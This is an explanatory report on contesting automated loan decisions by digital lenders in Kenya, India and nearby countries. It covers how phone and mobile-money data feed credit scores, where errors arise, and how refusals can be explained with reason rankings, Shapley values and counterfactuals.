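# Contesting Automated Loan Decisions Based on Phone and App Data in South Asia and East Africa

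## Digital lenders, phone data and what it means to contest a loan decision

A digital lender is a company that takes loan applications, decides on them and pays out the loans through a phone app or phone menu. In Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, these companies make loans too small to interest most bank branches, typically deciding within minutes. Usually no loan officer looks at the application. Software turns information about the applicant into a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of not repaying, and compares it with the lender's cut-off for approval.

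Many applicants have never borrowed from a bank, so lenders have no repayment history to score. They use alternative data instead, meaning information other than past formal borrowing, such as airtime purchases, text messages, handset details, and records of mobile money (accounts with a phone company for storing and sending cash). Some of that information is wrong, and even accurate information can lead to a bad or unfair decision. The borrower sees the decision as a short message on a screen. Whether they can get it changed depends first on who made it.

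### Who lends, and how the money moves

Phone companies and banks often lend together. The phone company provides the customers, payment records and phone menu, while the bank provides the money and the banking licence. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, runs the mobile-money service M-Pesa and uses it to offer M-Shwari, a savings and loan account, with the bank NCBA. Fuliza, an overdraft on the M-Pesa account, works the same way. A borrower with a complaint about M-Shwari faces both Safaricom, which has data on how she uses her phone, and NCBA, which owns the loan.

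App lenders such as Tala and Branch lend in their own name, without a phone company, and collect data from the handset with the applicant's permission. In India and Pakistan, the lender behind an app is commonly a non-bank finance company. The brand in an Indian app store may belong to a separate technology firm that finds customers for the lender, so a borrower may never learn the lender's name.

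Kenyan borrowers can at least look up their lender in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), which gives each company's telephone number, email address, street address and licence date. The list includes small credit firms as well as ASA International Kenya, which is part of an international microfinance group and received its licence in December 2025. Kenya's government also lends by phone, through its Hustler Fund. According to Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026), the minister in charge put the number of borrowers at 28 million by July 2026 and lending at about Sh50 million a day.

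Applying takes little effort. The borrower installs an app or dials a short USSD code that opens a text menu, gives an identity number and accepts terms that usually include permission to use personal data. USSD works on even the cheapest phones. The lender then shows a limit and a fee, the borrower picks an amount, and the money arrives in a mobile-money or bank account. Fuliza customers skip these steps. When a customer's balance is too low for a payment, Fuliza covers the shortfall, and Safaricom takes the repayment from the next money the customer receives.

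These loans are usually due within a month, often within one or two weeks, and carry high effective interest rates, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025). The report also notes that every digital payment leaves a record that can support a later credit application. A phone company therefore has records on which to base a loan long before a bank does.

### From M-Shwari to 281 licensed lenders

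Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa, which later merged into NCBA, launched M-Shwari in November 2012. M-Pesa customers could open an account from their phone menu and borrow for thirty days at a fee of 7.5 percent, roughly 91 percent a year as simple interest. The bank had no credit history for most of them, so the partners scored them on Safaricom's records of how they bought airtime and moved money. The bank launched similar products in Tanzania with Vodacom in 2014 (M-Pawa) and in Uganda with MTN in 2016 (MoKash). Tala and Branch built their Kenyan businesses over the same years, and Fuliza followed in 2019. In Bangladesh, City Bank began offering small loans through the mobile-money service bKash in 2021.

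For most of that decade Kenya had no licensing regime for lenders that were neither banks nor microfinance banks. In 2021 Parliament gave the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) the power to license them as "digital credit providers". The law now calls them non-deposit-taking credit providers, though CBK still used the older name in its 2026 notices. By 1 October 2026 CBK had received more than 900 applications since March 2022 and licensed 281 lenders, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026).

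The licensed lenders' loans have grown about as fast as the list of lenders. Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), a news summary of the regulator's annual supervision report, shows that outstanding loans rose from Sh55.2 billion in December 2024 to Sh110.1 billion a year later, when there were 195 licensed lenders and 6.74 million active loan accounts. Outstanding loans had reached Sh153.8 billion (about US$1.18 billion) by June 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Individual loans remain small. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food* reports that the average was Sh16,341 (around US$125) in December 2025, up from Sh13,917 a year before, and that people increasingly borrow for food and school fees.

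The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) attributed the growth in 2025 mainly to the larger number of licensed lenders. A company that was already lending adds its whole loan book to the total on the day it gets a licence, so part of the doubling comes from counting more lenders. CBK's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) states that licensed lenders had granted 8.37 million loans worth Sh150.56 billion as of May 2026, a figure that is widely quoted. It probably covers only loans still on the books, not all loans made since licensing began, because it nearly matches the outstanding balance for June, and companies making loans of a few weeks would have lent far more than that over four years.

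The 281 lenders are not the whole market either. Banks also lend by phone, some on a very large scale, and CBK regulates them as banks. KCB, one of the country's biggest, lent Sh544 billion through mobile loans in 2025, 30 percent more than the year before, and Pulse Kenya's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day* reports that the bank credited better customer scoring for part of the rise. (The yearly total includes every repeat loan to the same customer, so it is not directly comparable with the outstanding balances above.) At NCBA, digital lending brought in 31.9 percent of pre-tax profit in 2025. Fuliza led the growth while M-Shwari volumes fell slightly, according to TechTrendsKE's *NCBA Leans on Digital Loans as Mobile Credit Scales Across Its Business* (2026). The journalist Victor Amadala (2026), citing CBK, writes that nearly eight in ten loans in Kenya are now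 made through digital channels.

Surveys of borrowers are better than lenders' records for comparing countries. The World Bank's Global Findex surveys how people save, borrow and pay, and its latest round covered about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024 (World Bank, *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion*, 2025). In Kenya, 32 percent of adults had borrowed from their mobile-money provider in the past year, and 25 percent had no other formal loan. In Uganda, 22 percent had borrowed this way, nearly all of them without any other formal loan, compared with 4 percent across low- and middle-income economies. These figures include advances of airtime and data, so they somewhat overstate cash lending.

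For Tanzania and South Asia, the survey gives only a rough upper limit. The World Bank also asked about loans received through a mobile phone by people who had no mobile-money loan, bank loan or credit card. Only seven economies, all in Sub-Saharan Africa, reached 5 percent on that measure, and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Tanzania were not among them. The measure does not show the size of India's app-loan market, because it excludes anyone who borrowed from both an app and a bank in the same year, and Indian borrowers whose app loans came from finance companies may well have reported them as ordinary loans from a financial institution.

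South Asian lenders also have different data available. In Pakistan, 23 percent of adults have an account of any kind, and 90 percent of those account owners made or received a digital payment, so only about one adult in five leaves a payment record in their own name. The share of account owners who made or received a digital payment was 54 percent in India and 78 percent in Bangladesh. Where such records are scarce, a lender has more reason to look at the data on an applicant's phone.

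### The decisions a borrower may want to contest

A refusal is the easiest loan decision to notice. The loan limit, the most a borrower may take, is easier to miss. If someone asks for Sh10,000 for school fees and is offered Sh1,000, her application counts as an approval rather than a refusal, even though the loan is too small to cover the fees.

A loan's price is a decision about the individual borrower only if the lender varies the fee with her score. Many lenders that offer loans through phone menus charge everyone the same fee, so a borrower who objects to it is complaining about the product rather than about how the lender assessed her.

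A lender may also cut a customer's limit later, because it scores existing customers again as new data come in. It can do this without a new application from the customer and sometimes without notice. An overdraft customer may find out when a shop payment that would have gone through the week before fails.

A credit bureau is a licensed company that collects repayment records from lenders and reports them to other lenders. A negative listing is a bureau entry stating that a person has failed to repay. Unlike a refusal, which rests on a prediction, a listing is a claim about the past that is either true or false. A wrong entry by one lender can also lead to a refusal by another, which has no way of knowing that the entry is disputed.

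The Central Bank of Kenya said it licensed lenders in response to public concerns about high costs, unethical debt collection and the abuse of personal information. It did not list wrong refusals or unexplained loan limits among those concerns.

### What it takes to contest one

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and have the decision changed if the dispute succeeds. For a phone loan, this involves five steps.

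1. The borrower has to know that software made the decision. Many data protection laws attach special rights to a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human part in it, and a person who reads only "you do not qualify at this time" cannot tell whether she has those rights.
2. She needs the reasons for refusal, the factors that the lender states as having led it to decline. "Low score" does not help her, since it restates the refusal.
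3. She has to be able to get wrong data put right, whether the lender, the phone company or a credit bureau holds them. This is data correction.
4. She needs human review, a fresh look at the decision by a person with the power to change it. A call-centre agent who can only read the result back to her does not provide one.
5. If the lender stands firm, she needs an outside body to appeal to, such as a regulator, an ombudsman or a court.

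Scholars disagree about what contestability should cover. Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), analysed submissions from people and organisations on a proposed Australian ethics framework for AI. The submitters disagreed about what contestability involves, but broadly saw it as a protection for individuals and expected it to resemble existing ways of challenging decisions by human officials. Marco Almada, in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), argues that a right to challenge a decision after the fact achieves little unless designers prepare for challenges while building the system. For a digital lender, that would include keeping the data and the version of the scoring model behind each refusal, because a reviewer could not examine the decision later without them.

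Cost is the harder obstacle. On the average Kenyan loan of Sh16,341, a fee of 7.5 percent earns the lender about Sh1,200, and half an hour of a competent reviewer's time could use up much of that. A day at a regulator's office may cost the borrower more than the loan was worth. Lenders can fairly argue that reviewing every refusal individually would make these loans more expensive or end them. That argument is much weaker for negative listings, which can shut a person out of credit from many lenders at once, and it does not apply to steps that software can do cheaply, such as stating the reasons for a decision.

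### Wrong input, wrong prediction, unfair rule

The same short message can hide quite different faults, and the remedy for one does nothing for another.

A wrong input is false information about the applicant, such as a repaid loan that still shows as unpaid or someone else's default filed under her identity number. Documents can often prove the error. The remedy is to correct the data and then score the applicant again, because correcting the record does not by itself change the lender's decision.

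A lender can have accurate data about an applicant and still wrongly predict that she will default. Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 20 percent, and its estimates are perfect. Of a hundred applicants just over that line, about eighty would have repaid. The lender has made no error it could have detected, and no refused applicant can prove that she is one of the eighty. Evidence that the score left out, such as a payslip or a shop's sales book, can help her if a human reviewer has the authority to give it weight. A small trial loan would also let her show that she repays, if the lender were willing to offer one.

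A rule can be unfair even when the data are right and the prediction is sound. A model might give lower scores to applicants who own cheap handsets, or who make few calls because they share a phone with a husband. Correcting the data does not help these applicants, and a reviewer who applies the same rule will reach the same result. Someone has to change the rule for every applicant, and that usually takes a regulator, a court or a lender that has looked for the problem itself.

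*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) distinguishes schemes that give people only a procedure for objecting from schemes that also give them substantive rights, meaning standards that the decision itself has to meet. This distinction explains why unfair rules are so hard to contest. A procedure is enough when the input is false, because the input can be checked against the facts. But a borrower who objects to an unfair rule also needs a law that forbids it, because lenders are generally free to choose whom they lend to and can otherwise refuse her again.

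She would also need to show that the rule exists, which is rarely possible from the figures available to outsiders. The World Bank found that women borrowed less than men from mobile-money providers, with a gap of 16 percentage points in Kenya and 13 in Uganda. Scoring may be part of the cause, but the same gap would appear if women applied less often or had less money moving through their accounts. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need data on rejected applications as well as loans made.

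## How phone and app data become a loan decision

Lenders keep their scoring models secret, so outsiders learn about them mostly from researchers whom a lender has let in. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) provides the closest recent look. Between February and November 2025, Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi and followed four startups that build credit scores or the software behind them. He attended eleven industry events and interviewed 30 people from startups, banks, phone companies and policy bodies for about 38 hours. One startup gave him an anonymised scoring dataset of more than 80,000 rows. The startups worked mostly online, so he observed them in person only occasionally, and many of the study's figures come from interviewees' memories. The study uses pseudonyms for all the startups and interviewees.

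### Getting the data

A phone company can score a customer from its own records, without access to the handset. Its rivals want those records too. At a 2025 workshop in Nairobi on sharing financial data, participants blamed the lack of progress on Safaricom's hold on payment data, while people from phone companies and banks argued against giving away data they had paid to collect.

Other lenders have to get the data from the applicant's phone. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at a lender with more than three million borrowers in Kenya. The applicant grants access to the phone's data and answers a short survey about income, work and the purpose of the loan. The lender's software then computes a score between 0 and 1. Refused applicants can apply again after 30 days. The lender gave the researchers data from 2018 to January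 2022, covering text messages, contact lists and the phone masts applicants had passed.

Text messages matter most, because M-Pesa, banks and shops send one after nearly every transaction. Mwesigwa's interviewees regarded "SMS scraping" as the gold standard. Software inside an app copies the messages, and a program called a parser picks out amounts, dates and senders to assemble an unofficial M-Pesa statement. A product lead at a bank that buys such data admitted that the result is "not 100% accurate". The parser also depends on people who know how Kenyans spend money. One data scientist spent four hours reading transaction messages, and a contractor's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley firm and added sports betting and food to the firm's list of categories.

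### What Google Play's rules changed

Google runs the Play store, the main source of Android apps, and has restricted apps' access to this data in stages. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, warned developers that the store would remove apps that asked to read texts or call logs unless the developers filed a declaration. In April 2023, Google announced that personal loan apps could no longer read contacts or photos (PhoneArena, *Google restricts loan shark apps from preying on you or your contacts*), starting on 31 May (City AM, *Google bans personal loan apps from accessing sensitive data*). Some lenders had been harassing people who paid late, and copied contact lists let them reach those borrowers' friends and family.

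Google's current *Financial Services* policy goes further and bars loan apps from reading contacts, photos, videos, shared storage, precise location, phone numbers or the full list of installed apps. A lender that distributes its app through Google Play can therefore no longer count an applicant's contacts, check whether she has a betting app or track her movements closely. *Google Play Personal Loans Policy*, by credolab, a company that sells scores based on phone data, lists the same data as no longer available and promotes a product that keeps to "permitted, stable signals".

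Text messages are not on the list of banned items. They fall under the separate rule on texts and call logs, and Google may approve access for uses such as managing money or making payments by text. *Does Android still allow lenders to scrap SMS from phones for scoring*, by the lending software company Lendsqr, concludes that the conditions exclude most loan apps. That seems to conflict with what Mwesigwa heard in Nairobi years after the rule took effect. Part of the explanation may be that scoring firms put their collection software into banking and other finance apps as well as their own. Mwesigwa and colleagues write that some of this collection is on the edge of the law or outside it.

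The rules do not cover what a phone company records on its own network, so they probably strengthened Safaricom and its partner banks against app lenders. They also pushed app lenders towards financial data. This helps borrowers who want to dispute a decision, because they can compare a weekly income figure with their M-Pesa statements but have nothing to compare with a rating of their social circle.

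Another rule in the same policy bars apps that promote personal loans due in full within 60 days. Read literally, it excludes the one-month loans typical in Kenya, but it doesn't cover loans offered through a phone menu, which don't go through the app store.

### From records to a score

Before a scoring model can use the messages, engineers turn them into features, which are numbers that describe the applicant, such as her average weekly income or how often her balance falls to zero. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, derived about 5,500 features from call records alone, including whether use was growing and whether it followed a monthly rhythm that might indicate a salary. In practice, lenders use far fewer. Mwesigwa's interviewees usually aimed for under 20, and one dismissed companies' claims to use thousands as a "PR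 exercise".

Some features used in credit scores are themselves estimates. Creditinfo's *Boosted Score White Paper* (2025) describes a Kenyan score that the credit bureau built with the financial technology firm Kamoa from bureau records, mobile-money flows, airtime purchases and device data. When an applicant's mobile-money records are missing, a second model, trained on 48,567 people, estimates her cash flow from her credit history and other signals. Her score could then depend partly on that estimate.

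Training the model also requires a repayment label for each past loan, which records how the loan ended. The lender has to decide what counts as default. The phone company that supplied Björkegren and Grissen's data used 15 days overdue, while Creditinfo uses 90. A trader who pays three weeks late has therefore defaulted under the phone company's definition but not under Creditinfo's.

A new lender has no labels because it has not yet lent to anyone. Banks in Nairobi dealt with this by using expert scorecards, in which experienced credit officers assign points to traits they believe matter. A consultant who worked on some of the earliest Kenyan scores told Mwesigwa that this was guesswork, "but expert guesswork".

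Once there are enough labels, a program fits the model. It chooses a weight for each feature so that the predicted chances of default match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that his team normally uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the weighted features and converts the total, z, into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

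Here is an invented lender with invented weights:

z = 0.5 − 0.5 × (years of mobile-money history) − 0.3 × (weekly inflow in thousands of shillings) + 0.9 × (unpaid loans seen in text messages)

Suppose an applicant has used mobile money for 2 years, receives 3 thousand shillings a week, and has messages showing 1 unpaid loan. Then z = 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −0.5, and her estimated chance of default is 38 percent. The lender approves applicants at 25 percent or below, so it refuses her.

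The weights show how much each fact matters. An additional unpaid loan multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5 (e^0.9), while another year of history divides them by about 1.6. The weights reflect how often people with similar records defaulted in the past, not what caused them to default. Some lenders use more complex models, such as random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees and have no short list of weights to read.

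### The cut-off and the first limit

The choice of cut-off is a business decision. A strict cut-off excludes defaulters but also many people who would have repaid. Creditinfo built its score from more than 10 million records of loans made between October 2023 and October 2024, and tested it on about a fifth of the data, which it had set aside. At the threshold for "low risk", the score classed 47 percent of good customers as bad, the best result of the four scores compared. The company also reports a "bad rate" of 10.9 percent, which it defines as the share of bad customers classed as good but seems to treat elsewhere as the default rate among approved customers. These figures come from a company promoting its product, and a lender could choose a more generous threshold.

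Nairobi lenders often offer very small loans, sometimes less than a dollar, instead of refusing applicants outright. A data scientist at one startup, which the study calls Moonshot, described two applicants who could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings. If something in one applicant's past use looks worrying, she gets a smaller limit, which rises later if she behaves well. He did not see this as a penalty. At one large bank, the credit bureau's data make up 85 percent of the final score and the bank's own score makes up the other 15 percent. The bank then checks what the customer can afford, so someone judged able to repay 1,500 shillings might get a loan of 1,000.

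Loan limits usually rise as customers repay. According to Creditinfo's *Mobile Lending*, Kenyan limits began at around 500 shillings and later reached 50,000 or more. Lenders use an application model for new customers and a behavioural model, which draws on the customer's own repayments, for existing ones. The lender that Chen and colleagues studied considers payment history when setting later loan amounts and interest rates, and it accepts a new application only after the customer has repaid the last loan in full.

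Borrowers can take a long time to qualify for larger loans on better terms. Creditinfo describes Janet, a Nairobi vegetable seller who took 11 loans from two large digital lenders in three months, borrowed from seven smaller ones, and never defaulted, yet still received only small, short, expensive offers. Creditinfo uses her story to market its credit score, but its explanation is plausible. It reports that lenders have tended to send credit bureaus their defaults rather than full repayment histories, so the next lender may not see a borrower's good record.

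Lenders also worry about customers who deliberately try to raise their loan limits. When one bank found that people were moving money in and out of their accounts to do this, it added other features that cap how much account activity alone can raise a limit.

### How well phone data predict repayment

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

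Björkegren and Grissen ran the best-known early test of predicting default from phone records, using data from a phone company in an unnamed middle-income South American country. The company was moving customers from prepaid airtime to monthly bills. Of the 7,068 who accepted the offer, about 11 percent defaulted. The researchers had a median of 16 weeks of earlier call and text records for each customer, but no message content or mobile-money data. For customers with credit bureau files, models based on phone records reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76, against 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on the bureau files. The phone-based models did about as well for customers without files. The fifth of customers that the most cautious model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest.

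The design was strong because the company had accepted customers freely to learn who would pay, so the researchers could see whether people with poor or empty credit files paid their bills. But the study is old, with a first draft from January 2015, and it predicted unpaid phone bills rather than unpaid cash loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calls the method "directly portable" to East Africa. That is a reasonable hope, but results from South American phone bills cannot confirm it.

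*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) uses data much closer to an app lender's daily work. It covers about 417,000 applications made to a large Indian lender between February 2016 and November 2018. The lender approved about 272,000 of them. The applicants were mostly young people with salaries. The credit bureau score alone had an AUC of 0.59, and data such as installed apps and numbers of contacts and calls reached only 0.60. Adding detailed call patterns raised this to 0.66. In a separate machine learning test on loans not used to train the models, call patterns reached 0.74, against 0.59 for detailed records of income and spending.

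Some of the patterns would be awkward to explain to a refused customer. People with a dating app were 30 percent more likely to default, and defaulters tended to concentrate their calls on fewer people. Björkegren and Grissen had left out the identity of a customer's contacts because they were reluctant to let other people's behaviour affect her chances of a loan. Google Play now bars loan apps from collecting much of the data the Indian lender used, so the lender's results overstate what such an app could achieve with the same method today. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the Indian study, still concludes that phone data can widen access to credit without raising defaults.

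According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Shema's *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data* (2019), a study with a leading phone company in Rwanda, found that airtime top-ups alone performed about as well as a much broader set of customer records. If that holds elsewhere, lenders could drop many intrusive inputs with little loss in performance, and borrowers would have less data to check for mistakes.

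These accuracies are close to what lenders expect. Kenyan practitioners prefer the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC, minus one. A bank data scientist told Mwesigwa that a decent application model has a Gini of at least 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) and a good behavioural model has 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80). Given one defaulter and one repayer, a model with an AUC of 0.65 ranks the defaulter as the safer borrower about a third of the time. A lender can make money with such a model because it lends to thousands of people and needs to be right only on average.

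### When the score and the loan book disagree

Moonshot's first model relied on little more than how much money had passed through an applicant's account in six months and how much that amount varied. The team assumed that someone handling 1.5 million shillings would repay a loan of 500. Only about 20 percent of the borrowers repaid. The data scientist said that people with large cash flows did not mind the small penalties and were juggling five or six lenders, so they chose whom to pay first. The team then turned to surveys and focus groups to learn how borrowers think.

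Banks had similar surprises. A product lead with more than twenty years' experience recalled scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 that led to default rates of 15 to 30 percent. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that such a Gini should have meant default rates of 3 to 6 percent, so the true Gini must have been much lower. This goes too far, because Gini measures only how well a score ranks people. The default rate also depends on how many applicants are bad risks and where the lender sets the cut-off. A lender that approves almost everyone can have many defaults even if its score ranks applicants well.

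The same product lead expected 20 to 30 percent of first-time borrowers in the mass market not to repay. The rest keep borrowing, often for years, and their fees cover the losses.

Political decisions can also override a model. An engineering manager at a phone company told Mwesigwa that the designers of the government's Hustler Fund left out sports betting and account turnover because existing scores were excluding most of the population. The president also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus. Repayment was "well below 40%", the manager said, compared with around 60 percent for mobile loans generally. The repayment figures alone can't show how much of this gap was due to the missing inputs, because the fund dropped the usual penalty at the same time and many people may have regarded the money as a political gift.

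When digital lenders make small loans, their staff exercise judgement over the whole customer base rather than over individuals, by choosing the features, moving the cut-off or retraining the model. One large bank updates its behavioural models every month, so a customer's result could change from March to April with no change in her own record. In other kinds of lending, staff use their own judgement about individuals. An investment analyst looked past bureau reports to get to know the entrepreneur, and loan officers at savings cooperatives lent to people with negative listings because they knew them from church or the neighbourhood. One interviewee blamed these favours for the high level of bad loans.

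### Where errors enter

Several errors come from assuming that each person has one phone and one number and shares neither. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier and checks how many people use it to borrow. Twenty applications from one device in ten days, under four phone numbers, may well be fraud, but they may also come from a family or group of neighbours who share one good handset. Phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in cities.

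Phone companies also resell numbers that have been inactive for a set period. A former engineer at a large phone company described numbers that had passed through six or seven owners, most of whom had taken out digital loans. Lenders often fail to update their records when a number changes owners, so the new owner can inherit a stranger's debt and even a credit bureau listing.

Some borrowers change SIM cards to escape a debt, so lenders distrust new numbers. A woman who changed her number because she lost her phone then looks like she is avoiding a debt or, at best, like a new phone user. In the invented formula, each year of history left on the old number adds 0.5 to z.

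Parsers also make mistakes. If the software picks up a lender's reminder but misses the message confirming repayment, it counts the loan as unpaid, which adds 0.9 to z. Credit bureau files have gaps too. Creditinfo, itself a bureau, reports that some Kenyan lenders send no data, many report to only one bureau, and updates typically arrive monthly. As a result, a loan repaid last week can still look open.

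A lender may also use a model on people it was not fitted to. Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* presents a method for lenders entering a market where no one has borrowed yet. It estimates how future borrowers there will repay, using data on all customers in the original market, those among them who chose to borrow, and all customers in the new market. The method corrects for a different mix of customers, but it cannot correct for a country where the same behaviour means something else, for example where people top up airtime weekly because their employers pay them weekly. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Speakman and his co-authors later used data from one East African country to launch a loan product in another, but neither source gives a figure for how accurately the transferred model ranked borrowers.

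Models can also lose accuracy over time within one country. When Björkegren and Grissen fitted their models to earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the AUC of one standard model fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They then redesigned the models to compare only customers who had joined in the same week. The redesigned models started with a lower AUC, about 0.62, but it declined less over time.

Mistaken refusals are the hardest errors to find because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The data it uses to build its next model therefore don't show these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the Indian lender could have approved 42 percent of the applicants it refused while accepting only those with a predicted default risk of 10 percent or less. But they based those predictions on people the lender had approved, who may have differed from those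 it refused in ways the data do not show.

The only direct way to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. From April 2018, the Kenyan lender in Chen and colleagues' study approved a small number of randomly chosen applicants whom its score would have excluded. The study's main sample includes 5,023 of these people, who took 4.5 loans on average within about five months. All had repaid at least one loan, because the lender requires repayment before it accepts a new application. The sample leaves out those who defaulted, so it does not show what share of the refusals were mistaken. The number of random approvals was negligible compared with the number of refusals, and almost everyone else with a similar score had no chance to show that they would repay.

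## How a refusal can be explained

An applicant who suspects that a refusal was a mistake needs to know what led to it. A lender can explain a refusal in three main ways, and the invented applicant from the previous section shows how they differ. Her estimated chance of default was 38 percent, above the cut-off of 25 percent.

### Ranking the reasons

The simplest method compares her with a reference person, such as the average applicant, and calculates how much each difference adds to z, the total that the formula converts into a chance of default. Suppose the average applicant has 3 years of history, Sh4,000 a week and 0.2 unpaid loans. For each input, the lender subtracts the average from her value and multiplies the result by that input's weight.

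| Input | Her value | Average | Weight | Added to z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of mobile-money history | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.50 |
| Weekly inflow (Sh thousand) | 3 | 4 | −0.3 | +0.30 |
| Unpaid loans in messages | 1 | 0.2 | +0.9 | +0.72 |

The average applicant has a z of −2.02, which corresponds to a 12 percent chance of default. The refused applicant's three differences from that average add 1.52 and bring her z to −0.5. The unpaid loan is the main reason for refusal, followed by her short history and her low inflow.

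The order of the reasons depends on the reference person. If the lender compared her with its long-standing customers, and they averaged 5 years of history, her history would add 1.5 to z and become the main reason, even though nothing about her or the decision had changed. For its reasons to be meaningful, a lender has to fix the comparison in advance and use the same one for everybody.

### Shapley values

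Ranking reasons this way requires a short list of weights, which a random forest doesn't have. For such models, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It gives each input an importance value for one particular prediction. They proved that, among methods that add up the inputs' effects, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. That method uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

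The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score the model would give on average if it had only the inputs in S, with the others varying as they do among applicants. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds to the inputs already known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is input i's average contribution over all the orders.

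In a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Each unknown input contributes its weight times its average, so revealing input i always changes the score by the same amount:

φᵢ = weightᵢ × (valueᵢ − averageᵢ)

Those are the numbers in the table. A lender with a simple scorecard gains nothing from the more elaborate method.

Order does matter if the lender explains the chance of default instead of z, because the conversion from z to a percentage follows a curve. An unpaid loan raises the average applicant's chance from 12 to 21 percent. If the lender first accounts for the short history and low inflow, the same loan raises it from 23 to 38 percent. Averaged over all the orders, with unknown inputs held at their averages, the unpaid loan adds about 12 percentage points, the short history 9 and the low inflow 5. These add up to the 26-point difference between her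 and the average applicant.

### The smallest change that would have worked

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way to explain a decision without disclosing how the model works. The lender alters the inputs, runs the model again and reports a change that leads to approval.

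The invented applicant's z has to fall from −0.5 to about −1.1, where the chance of default is 25 percent. Each extra Sh1,000 a week lowers z by 0.3, so she needs about Sh2,000 more a week. The lender could write that it would have approved her if Sh5,000 a week had come into her account.

That is only one of several true explanations of the refusal. The lender would also have approved her with no unpaid loan (20 percent), with about 14 more months of history, or with six more months of history and a weekly inflow of Sh4,200. To decide which change is smallest, the lender has to put years, shillings and loans on one scale. One way is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If history typically varies by one year and inflow by Sh2,000, the extra inflow is a smaller change than waiting. If history varies by two years, waiting is the smaller change. The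 lender can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without stating anything false.

Wachter and colleagues discuss explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or change future decisions. These aims can conflict. Suppose the applicant has repaid the loan but the lender's software missed the confirmation message. A notice about weekly inflow would lead her to try to earn more money, when she only needs to show proof of repayment. To contest the refusal, she needs to know the values the lender used and where it got them, for instance that it counted one unpaid loan because of a reminder from a named lender on a given date.

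Counterfactuals are easier for a reviewer to check than ranked lists. If the lender has kept the model, the reviewer can enter Sh5,000 and see whether it approves the applicant.

### Whether the applicant can act on it

An inflow of Sh5,000 is two-thirds more than the applicant receives now. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) asked whether a refused person can do anything that would change the decision. In their method, the lender marks which inputs a person can change and by how much, then searches for the easiest set of changes that leads to approval. For some applicants no such set exists, and the lender can count them before it starts using the model.

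A second invented applicant has six months of history, a weekly inflow of Sh2,000 and no unpaid loans. The formula gives her a 41 percent chance of default. She has no debt to clear and no record to correct, so to qualify she would have to either wait about a year and a half or more than double her inflow. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Ustun and his co-authors found that people with lower incomes, fewer educational credentials and more debt face higher barriers to changing a decision. The same is probably true in phone lending, since people with small inflows are furthest from qualifying.

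Advice can also be harder to follow than it looks. If the lender averages inflow over six months and lets people reapply after 30 days, receiving Sh5,000 a week would not raise the first applicant's average to that level by then. She would need to receive about Sh16,000 a week for four weeks.

Some reasons for refusal contain no advice. The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes why a lender refused someone from how that person can get approved next time. One of its sample explanations is that the applicant would have met the threshold with a credit score 50 points higher. If that score is the lender's own, the explanation is no more useful to the applicant than "low score", but if it comes from a credit bureau, the applicant at least knows which file to ask for.

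Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, argues in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that lenders should explain every automated refusal in plain language the customer understands, and that a system that can't do this isn't ready for use.

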